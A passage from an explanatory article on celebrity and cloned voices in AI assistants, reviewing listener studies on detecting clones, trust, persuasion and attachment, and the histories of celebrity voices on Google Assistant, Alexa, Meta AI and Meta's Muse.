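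Barrington and colleagues asked a separate group of 300 listeners to judge single clips, half of them clones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, gave groups of 50 British listeners a similar task with 40 human voices and 40 clones, each made from about four minutes of speech. They also tested generic synthetic voices that didn't copy a particular person. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, reported on a much larger online game in which 1,768 people judged real speech and the output of 138 synthetic speech systems. Some of the real speech in the game came from recordings of public figures, but none of the three experiments gave separate results for famous voices.

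The table gives the share of clips that people judged to be real, so a fake that fooled everyone would score 100 percent.

| Experiment | Real speech judged real | Synthetic speech judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones in a test that also included generic voices | 72% | 70% |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 64% | 29% |
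| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 64% | 39% |

Listeners in Lavan's study could barely, if at all, tell cloned voices from human ones. But the researchers had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both kinds of clip, and each voice spoke only one sentence. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately. Listeners would therefore recognize a thirty-second answer from Meta AI as artificial more often than a single sentence, unless someone had edited it first.

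Müller and Choong were more concerned about real speech. Players in the new game correctly accepted 64.1 percent of real clips, down from 72.7 percent in a 2021 version. Their success with fakes hardly changed, going from 72.9 to 71.2 percent. Müller and Choong concluded that people had started to distrust genuine recordings, rather than become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

Lavan's results suggest a less worrying explanation. In one test, listeners heard 40 human voices mixed with generic synthetic ones and correctly identified the human voices 81 percent of the time. Another group heard the same human recordings on the same day, but mixed with clones, and identified them correctly only 62 percent of the time. Public trust had not changed between the two tests. Hearing better fakes was enough to make people doubt real voices, and the fakes in Müller and Choong's game had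 also improved since 2021. Players may be much less suspicious outside a game that asks them to find fakes.

### Trust in a voice people know

Lavan and colleagues asked listeners to rate how trustworthy each voice sounded, from 0 to 100, before revealing that any were synthetic. Clones of strangers averaged 58.9 and real voices 57.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In the comparison between generic synthetic voices and real ones, the generic voices averaged 57.9 and the real voices 53.8, a statistically significant difference. Different people rated the clones and the generic voices, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign that copying a real person's voice earns more trust than inventing one. If the actors' voices do make Meta's assistant sound more trustworthy, the extra trust would have to come from who the actors are.

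People seem to judge cloned voices more harshly when they know the original voice. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* used recordings and clones of the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated their own and their friend's voices, and 47 strangers rated the same clips. Those who knew a voice found its clone less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recording, or at best about equal. The strangers tended to prefer the clones, possibly because the software shifts unusual accents and speaking styles towards a norm that people like. Clones that sounded more like the original got higher ratings, both when people rated their own voice and when they rated a friend's.

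Fans who have listened to an actor for decades may react more like the friends. If so, Dench's greatest admirers would be the hardest users to please, while someone who barely knew her would hear an agreeable older Englishwoman. This is a guess, because fans don't share a history with a film star the way friends do with each other.

Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice*, came closer to Meta's situation. They recruited followers of two online content creators and asked them to rate the creator's personality from memory. The followers then watched an animated character say the same words in a clone of the creator's voice and in a clone of an unknown person's voice, and rated the character each time. For each trait, the researchers calculated

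distance = |rating of the creator − rating of the character|

If the creator's reputation rubbed off on the character, this distance would be smaller with the familiar voice.

It was not significantly smaller for trust, likability, competence or four of the five personality traits. Only extraversion showed a significant effect (p = 0.041), with an effect size of r = 0.39, which is usually considered moderate. One significant result in eight tests is not very convincing, because if the voice had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would be significant about a third of the time. An earlier pilot with 17 students and their lecturer's voice had shown significant effects for likability and agreeableness, but neither held up in the larger study.

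With only 65 of the creator's followers in the study, a small effect on trust could easily have gone unnoticed. The character's stiff face also distracted people, which would not be a problem for an assistant that only speaks. Still, many of the followers remarked on the resemblance. They recognized the voice but did not judge the character to be much more like the creator.

The clearest case of a voice increasing trust involves the listener's own voice rather than a celebrity's. In *Digital Lyrebirds*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray had people play an investment game with a talking bot. In the usual form of this game, a player decides how much money to give a partner, the money grows, and the partner decides how much to return. Giving more shows more trust. Players trusted the bot significantly more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice, especially when the audio was clear. Telling players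 that their partner was a machine did not measurably reduce the effect.

Part of the reason was that players felt the bot was similar to them, an effect John Cena's voice cannot have on most people. A researcher who studies the persuasive power of voices like one's own made the same distinction in an interview with the science magazine Nautilus, calling celebrities "a slightly different case". The finding about disclosure is more relevant to Meta, because everyone who uses Meta AI knows that it is software. The voice in the game swayed players even when they knew the bot was software.

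### Selling, persuading and keeping people talking

Rajiv Garg, who studies information systems at Emory University, became interested in celebrity voices when Amazon introduced them for Alexa in 2019, and wondered what Samuel L. Jackson's voice could sell. According to *Expert Insight*, from Emory's Goizueta Business School, Garg and two colleagues analysed more than 300 samples of celebrity voices and sorted them into six types: ostentatious, colloquial, friendly, authoritative, seductive and suave. They could not legally clone the celebrities' voices, so they made synthetic voices of each type and used them to read advertisements for a shoe and an office chair.

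The results were mixed. When the advertisement was purely practical, the type of voice had no significant effect on whether people asked for more information. When it stressed luxuries such as Italian leather or a massage function, people asked more often if the voice was ostentatious, seductive or authoritative. But an ostentatious voice made them less willing to buy the luxury version, perhaps because it made the product sound gimmicky, and seductive voices reduced interest in buying in every case. The researchers compared so many combinations of voice, product and listener that some of these differences may be due to chance.

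A voice can attract attention without helping a sale, which is a useful finding for Meta. A user might ask Awkwafina's voice a dozen questions for fun and ignore all its recommendations. People can also evidently find a voice familiar when it belongs to no real person. About 15 percent of participants in Garg's study said they had heard the voices before, although the researchers had only just created them.

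Speech may be less persuasive than writing. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo compared recommendations from a smart speaker, a talking phone and text on a phone screen in an online experiment with 180 people. People found the text most persuasive, and the smart speaker made them most concerned about security. Giving the assistant a human name made them less concerned about their autonomy. The experiment used ordinary voices and names. Meta's celebrity voices came with the names of people users already liked, so they might make users even less wary, but nobody has tested this.

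Meta could also have made its assistant more appealing without hiring anyone. Penn State's Smeal business school reported that a moderate speaking speed made people more likely to use a digital assistant, and that short exchanges earned more trust than monologues. Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, recommended letting users choose among a range of tones, ages and genders, which could make them more comfortable and keep them using the assistant. If people talked to Meta's assistant more after the launch, the reason might therefore have been the choice of voices rather than the actors. To test this, Meta would have to give some users a menu with the actors and others an equally varied menu without them, then compare how long each group talked.

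A likable assistant does not always persuade people. NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation* describes an experiment in which a voice assistant gave people false information about COVID-19 vaccines. Among unvaccinated participants, 25 of the 50 whose assistant had a personality similar to their own said afterwards that they would get the vaccine, compared with 16 of the other 58, or about 28 percent. The researchers had not expected a similar personality to make people more resistant to false claims. The groups were small, and people who say they will get a vaccine may not get it.

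One plausible effect of a celebrity voice is that listeners trust the language model more. People have enjoyed Kristen Bell's work for years, and some of that goodwill may pass, unearned, to a model that speaks in her voice. A wrong answer about medicine would then sound more believable in her voice than in a generic one, even though users know she didn't write it.

A famous voice may also remind people that they are hearing a performance. Most listeners know that Judi Dench is an actress, not an expert on mortgage rates, so they might be more sceptical when they hear her voice explain them. A calm, generic voice doesn't have this effect and may pass more easily for that of a neutral expert.

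The experiment with the content creators fits the idea of a performance slightly better, because followers recognised the voice without transferring their trust. But those who noticed the resemblance did not necessarily become more sceptical, and the experiment did not ask people to act on advice. The answer probably also depends on the subject. Few people would be misled by a joke in Keegan-Michael Key's voice, but a user with chest pains has more to lose from misplaced confidence. Researchers could test this directly by giving people a mixture of right and wrong answers in Dench's voice and in a generic one, then counting how many wrong answers they accepted in each.

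### Attachment

A fan can feel close to an actor who doesn't know the fan exists, a one-sided attachment that psychologists call a parasocial relationship. Films and interviews sustain this attachment but can't reply to the fan, whereas an assistant with the actor's voice answers questions and asks how the user's day went. This makes the relationship feel less one-sided, even though the actor is still unaware of it. That feeling could make the relationship more comforting or harder to give up.

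The best evidence on voices and attachment comes from a randomised trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, although it did not involve celebrities. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people assigned to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, in open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, how much people socialised with others, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

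None of these outcomes differed significantly between the assigned groups. In March 2025, the first version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported effects of voice on loneliness and dependence. The revised abstract no longer does, so articles that cite the first version for the benefits or dangers of voice are out of date.

The trial could have missed a small effect, which might still matter in an app with hundreds of millions of users. If the three groups were equal in size, each had 327 people. A simple comparison of two such groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to roughly the 59th. The trial therefore makes a large average effect of an engaging voice unlikely, at least over four weeks, but it doesn't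 rule out a strong effect on a few vulnerable people.

The participants sent or received more than 300,000 messages, or about eleven per person per day. Those who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so this result does not establish that heavy use is harmful. Someone who is becoming lonelier may well turn to a chatbot more often, which would produce the same pattern.

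In the trial, people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it also showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. Their chatbot did not represent a particular person, but a fan of John Cena may feel trust and attraction before the assistant speaks. If those feelings lead to dependence, his voice could increase it among fans, even though the trial's engaging voice made no detectable difference on average. Dependence may instead have come first and made people fond of the chatbot, in which case Cena's voice would add little.

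## What became of celebrity voices in assistants

Users who grew attached to one of Meta's celebrity voices risked losing it. Some owners of the company's Ray-Ban smart glasses asked on its support forum where the actors had gone. In a post titled *What happen to celebrity voices?*, De.La.Beatrix described exchanging a faulty pair for a newer model, finding only three voices on the menu and hating all of them. The software versions mentioned in the discussion suggest it took place around November or December 2025.

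Meta's staff treated the missing voices as a fault and did not say that the company had withdrawn them. They asked for bug reports, which Meta said would help its engineers "get your favorite celebs back in your glasses". One user got the voices back by updating the phone app. Another could no longer see them on the menu, but Kristen Bell's voice, which they had chosen earlier, still worked.

### The five voices since launch

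Meta brought the five actors' voices to its AI glasses on 16 December 2024, almost three months after Connect, according to its *AI glasses release notes* (2026). Only people in the United Kingdom could choose Judi Dench. In April 2025 Meta added that the celebrity voices were available only in the United States and the UK. The launch in the chat apps had excluded the UK.

Meta explained neither choice. Its assistant reached different countries at different times, which may explain most of the differences. But it doesn't explain why American glasses lacked Dench's voice, since they had the other four actors' voices. Perhaps Meta's licence for her voice covered only certain countries, or Meta believed Americans would not choose it.

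Meta does not appear to have announced the withdrawal of any of the five voices from any product, and its release notes for the glasses list no such change up to the end of June 2026. Its help pages explain how to choose a voice in the glasses' "Language and voice" settings, and give similar instructions for Quest headsets, but they do not name the voices on offer. The forum discussion is the last clear sign that people were using the celebrity voices. Meta could have dropped some since then without saying so, so users have to check the menu to see whether a particular voice, such as Dench's, is still available.

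### John Legend on Google Assistant

Google offered a celebrity voice five years before Meta did. In April 2019 it added the singer John Legend's voice to Google Assistant "for a limited time", in English in the United States. Google said users would hear him for "select content", such as a joke, the temperature outside, an explanation of why the sky is blue and answers to questions about himself. The assistant used one of its ordinary voices for everything else.

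Some of Legend's answers were recordings, and Google's WaveNet software generated others in a simulation of his voice, according to *John Legend is Leaving Google Assistant* (2020). Li (2020) reported in *John Legend’s Google Assistant celebrity voice disappearing later this month* that Google gradually extended the range of requests the voice could answer. People who had chosen Legend still heard the standard voice most of the time.

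Google removed John Legend's voice on 23 March 2020, eleven days before the first anniversary of its launch. It gave no reason, according to Android Central's *Google Assistant is losing John Legend's voice on March 23*. TechRadar's *Google Home smart speakers lose John Legend's voice* suggested that Google might have had only a limited-time agreement with him. The actress Issa Rae's voice, which Google had added in October 2019, remained available for the time being.

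### Samuel L. Jackson on Alexa

Amazon had already used celebrities on Alexa for short scripted performances, such as morning greetings from the comedian Chelsea Handler. An Amazon executive quoted by Digital Trends said that the company used to "script and record all of these interactions", but that new text-to-speech software could model a celebrity's voice directly.

The first voice Amazon made this way was Samuel L. Jackson's. It went on sale in December 2019 for 99 cents, and the price later rose to $4.99. The voice could tell jokes, report the weather, set timers and play music, and customers could choose a version that swore. According to GeekWire, it could not manage shopping lists or reminders, or work with skills, which are Alexa's add-on programs.

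In July 2021, Amazon added the voices of the actress Melissa McCarthy and the former basketball player Shaquille O'Neal at $4.99 each. When it announced them, the company said Jackson's voice had been the top-selling digital purchase on its website on launch day.

Amazon ended all three celebrity voices in 2023. It first gave 30 April as the last day for Jackson's voice, then moved the date to 7 June. It kept McCarthy's and O'Neal's voices until 30 September. "After three years, we're winding down celebrity voices," a spokesperson told GeekWire. The statement did not include a reason. Customers could ask for a refund, and some had already found that the voice they had bought no longer worked.

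### From a list of lines to any sentence

A weather report shows why recordings alone were never enough. An assistant covering 1,000 towns, 100 temperatures and 20 kinds of weather would need two million possible sentences. At five seconds each, they would take an actor about 116 days of nonstop recording. Joining separate recordings of towns and temperatures would save time, but the assistant still couldn't use them to talk about other subjects, such as football.

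With text-to-speech, the main expense comes at the start, when the company pays for the licence, the recording sessions and the training. After that, each new sentence costs very little and no longer requires another recording session.

The company also has less idea of what the voice will say. Google could check every line Legend recorded. Amazon's software could say any sentence in Jackson's voice, but Alexa at that time handled a fairly narrow range of requests. Amazon could therefore sell a clean version and one that swore, and know roughly what each would say. Meta joined the same kind of voice to a language model, whose replies are harder to predict.

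This made the voices more versatile. A reviewer asked Dench's voice to rap, which a prepared list of lines would not have included, but did not get much of a performance. In Tom's Guide's *I just had a conversation with Meta AI Voice*, the same reviewer thought the actors' voices sounded much like the originals and were "genuinely impressive", but found Meta's assistant somewhat more robotic than its rivals.

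A voice that can pronounce any sentence may still not work with every feature. lksd.2026 (2026), in *Meta AI Wayfarer Gen 1 Voice Change Announcements*, reported that Meta's glasses stopped announcing calls and text messages when set to the voice of the Bollywood actor Deepika Padukone, but announced them normally in the default voice. This could have been a temporary fault on one pair of glasses, but Jackson's voice had similar gaps. Each extra voice gives engineers more to test whenever they change the product.

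### New voices for India and for Kylie Jenner's glasses

Meta offers Padukone's voice to users in India, though she was not among the five actors named in 2024. Deccan Herald reported this in an article on the glasses' support for Kannada and Telugu. A user on Meta's forum who had lost the American voices found that switching the language to Indian English made hers available.

In June 2026 Meta added the voice of Kylie Jenner, whose sister Kendall had been the face of one of the 2023 characters. Jenner's voice is available only on the Starfire glasses, which she helped design. They cost $399, while the other two styles in the range start at $299. The Next Web's *Meta’s $399 Kylie Jenner glasses will talk back in her voice* (2026) reported that wearers can have Meta AI use her voice for everything from the setup instructions to the battery level.

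It is unclear how much of Kylie Jenner's voice on the Meta glasses is synthetic. "I recorded all these little lines," Jenner told ELLE, in an interview quoted by Hypebae's *Kylie Jenner Drops Meta Glasses With 'Rise and Shine' Greeting*. One line is her catchphrase, "rise and shine", for when the wearer puts the glasses on in the morning. But Gizmodo described a special voice for Meta AI "meant to sound like Kylie herself", and Dezeen quoted the brand as saying that her own voice powered the assistant. Meta may be using recordings for the set phrases and a clone for the rest, as Google did with John Legend.

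The Jenner deal makes more obvious commercial sense than the one with the five actors. Meta gave the actors' voices to people who were already using a free assistant, so a user who enjoyed talking to John Cena's voice brought in no money directly. Jenner's voice helps sell glasses, although the extra $100 buyers pay also gets them her design, a small gem on the lens and a mirror in the charging case.

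### Hundreds of voices for Muse

Meta chose voices without famous names for its newest product, a personal agent called Muse. It previewed spoken conversations with Muse at Connect on 23 September 2026 and began releasing them in the United States on 5 November. Users can talk to Muse in its app on phones, on the web and on Macs. Meta said they would have "hundreds of voices to choose from", such as one with the energy of a New Yorker or one with the flair of a pirate.

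A user starts a call with Muse by tapping a phone icon at the top of the conversation, and can change the voice style in the app at any time. Users can also show or hide Muse's animated face during the call (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode*). Voice conversations are due on Meta's glasses later.

Meta did not name a real person behind any of these voices in its announcement, and it has not said whose recordings it used to make them. Actors presumably recorded some of the speech, but a user who picks the pirate voice is choosing a manner and an accent. Meta can change or delete that voice without consulting a celebrity's agent.

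Offering hundreds of voices carries its own legal risk, because each added voice makes it more likely that one will happen to sound like someone well known. A chance resemblance should not be enough to win a case under the Midler rule, but David Greene's suit shows that a company may still have to answer such a claim in court.

Early coverage contains little evidence of how good the voices are. Gangwar's article is a news report and doesn't include a test of them. Alexandr Wang posted a video of himself asking Muse for advice and called it "sage and calm as always", but as Meta's AI chief he had an interest in praising it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta makes Muse agents speak*, was unconvinced, and wrote that Meta believed people wanted custom voices "despite similar options falling flat with users previously".

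Hutchinson's example was the celebrity characters from 2023, but the comparison is not very close, because someone who uses Muse to plan a trip can ignore the pirate completely. Hutchinson's doubt is more persuasive as a doubt about how long people will keep enjoying a comic accent.

### Michael Caine and The Odyssey

Performers can also license their voices through a specialist company that finds uses for them. ElevenLabs, whose voice-cloning software Barrington and colleagues used in their experiment, has built a library of voices and pays performers each time someone uses theirs. The actor Matthew McConaughey is one of its investors.

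On 23 June 2026, a few weeks before the premiere of Christopher Nolan's film of the *Odyssey*, an audiobook of Homer's poem came out, narrated by a synthetic version of the voice of Michael Caine, then 93. The 13-hour recording uses other voices from the ElevenLabs library for the rest of the cast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Name Is Michael Caine* (2026), an AFP report. In a statement, Caine praised the combination of classical storytelling and digital innovation.

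Thirteen hours is about 117,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace. Reading that much aloud would be a considerable effort for a man of 93, so a voice clone has a practical use here that it lacks in an assistant. Homer's text was also finished before the software read it, so Caine could check exactly what his voice would say. An editor can listen to the whole book, correct mispronounced names and regenerate bad lines before it goes on sale.

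This avoids most of the trouble that Meta had with its actors' voices. It also makes it easier to pay for each use, because a company can count the books or hours it sells. Meta could count its assistant's spoken answers in the same way, but paying an actor for each one would make its costs rise with the voice's popularity, whereas a fixed fee would stay the same regardless of use. It is not clear from the reports on Meta's deals whether any part of the actors' pay depended on use.

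### Why companies keep dropping famous voices

None of the three companies has given a real explanation for ending a celebrity voice or character. Several explanations are possible, and some have more evidence behind them than others.

Reputational risk has the least support as a reason for dropping a voice. Meta's staff were still helping people recover the celebrity voices months after the Wall Street Journal's embarrassing article of April 2025, and Jenner's voice arrived fourteen months after it. The scandal may have made unnamed voices more attractive for Muse, since a character such as a pirate has no reputation to damage, but Meta has not said so.

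Expiring licences explain the loss of John Legend's voice best, because Google called it temporary from the first day. They explain the loss of Amazon's voices less well. Amazon wound down all three in the same year, even though Jackson's had lasted three and a half years and the other two a little over two. This suggests that Amazon decided to close the whole programme, although the contracts may have determined the different end dates. Meta shut its 2023 characters before the licences ran out, so expiry cannot have forced it to. The five actors' licences reportedly had a fixed term too. If it was two years, Meta has already had to renew them or let them expire.

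Cost is better documented, at least for Meta. Fortune reported offers of millions of dollars for the actors' voices, and TechRadar's *Meta’s celebrity AI avatars go from celeb status to no-shows* reported that some of the celebrities in the 2023 project had also received millions. Nobody has published what Amazon paid Jackson. If it was $1 million, a figure used here only for scale, Amazon needed about 200,000 customers at $4.99 to recover it, or about a million at the introductory price. Each customer paid once and could use the voice for years, so Amazon had to keep it working with every change to Alexa even after sales slowed.

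The explanation also depends on whether the novelty wore off, because a high cost would not matter much if people kept using the voices. People were interested at first. Google said celebrity voices were among its users' most requested features, and Jackson's voice sold very well on the first day. In a 2019 Adobe survey, a third of participants wanted a celebrity voice as an option, and Dwayne Johnson was the favourite.

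There is much less evidence about what happened afterwards. The small followings of Meta's 2023 characters suggest that interest in them was limited, but they were a different product. It still seems most likely that Amazon made its decision because the novelty faded while the costs continued, since a company has little reason to end something that customers keep buying and using. Amazon must know how many people were still saying "Hey Samuel" a month after buying the voice, but it has not published the number.
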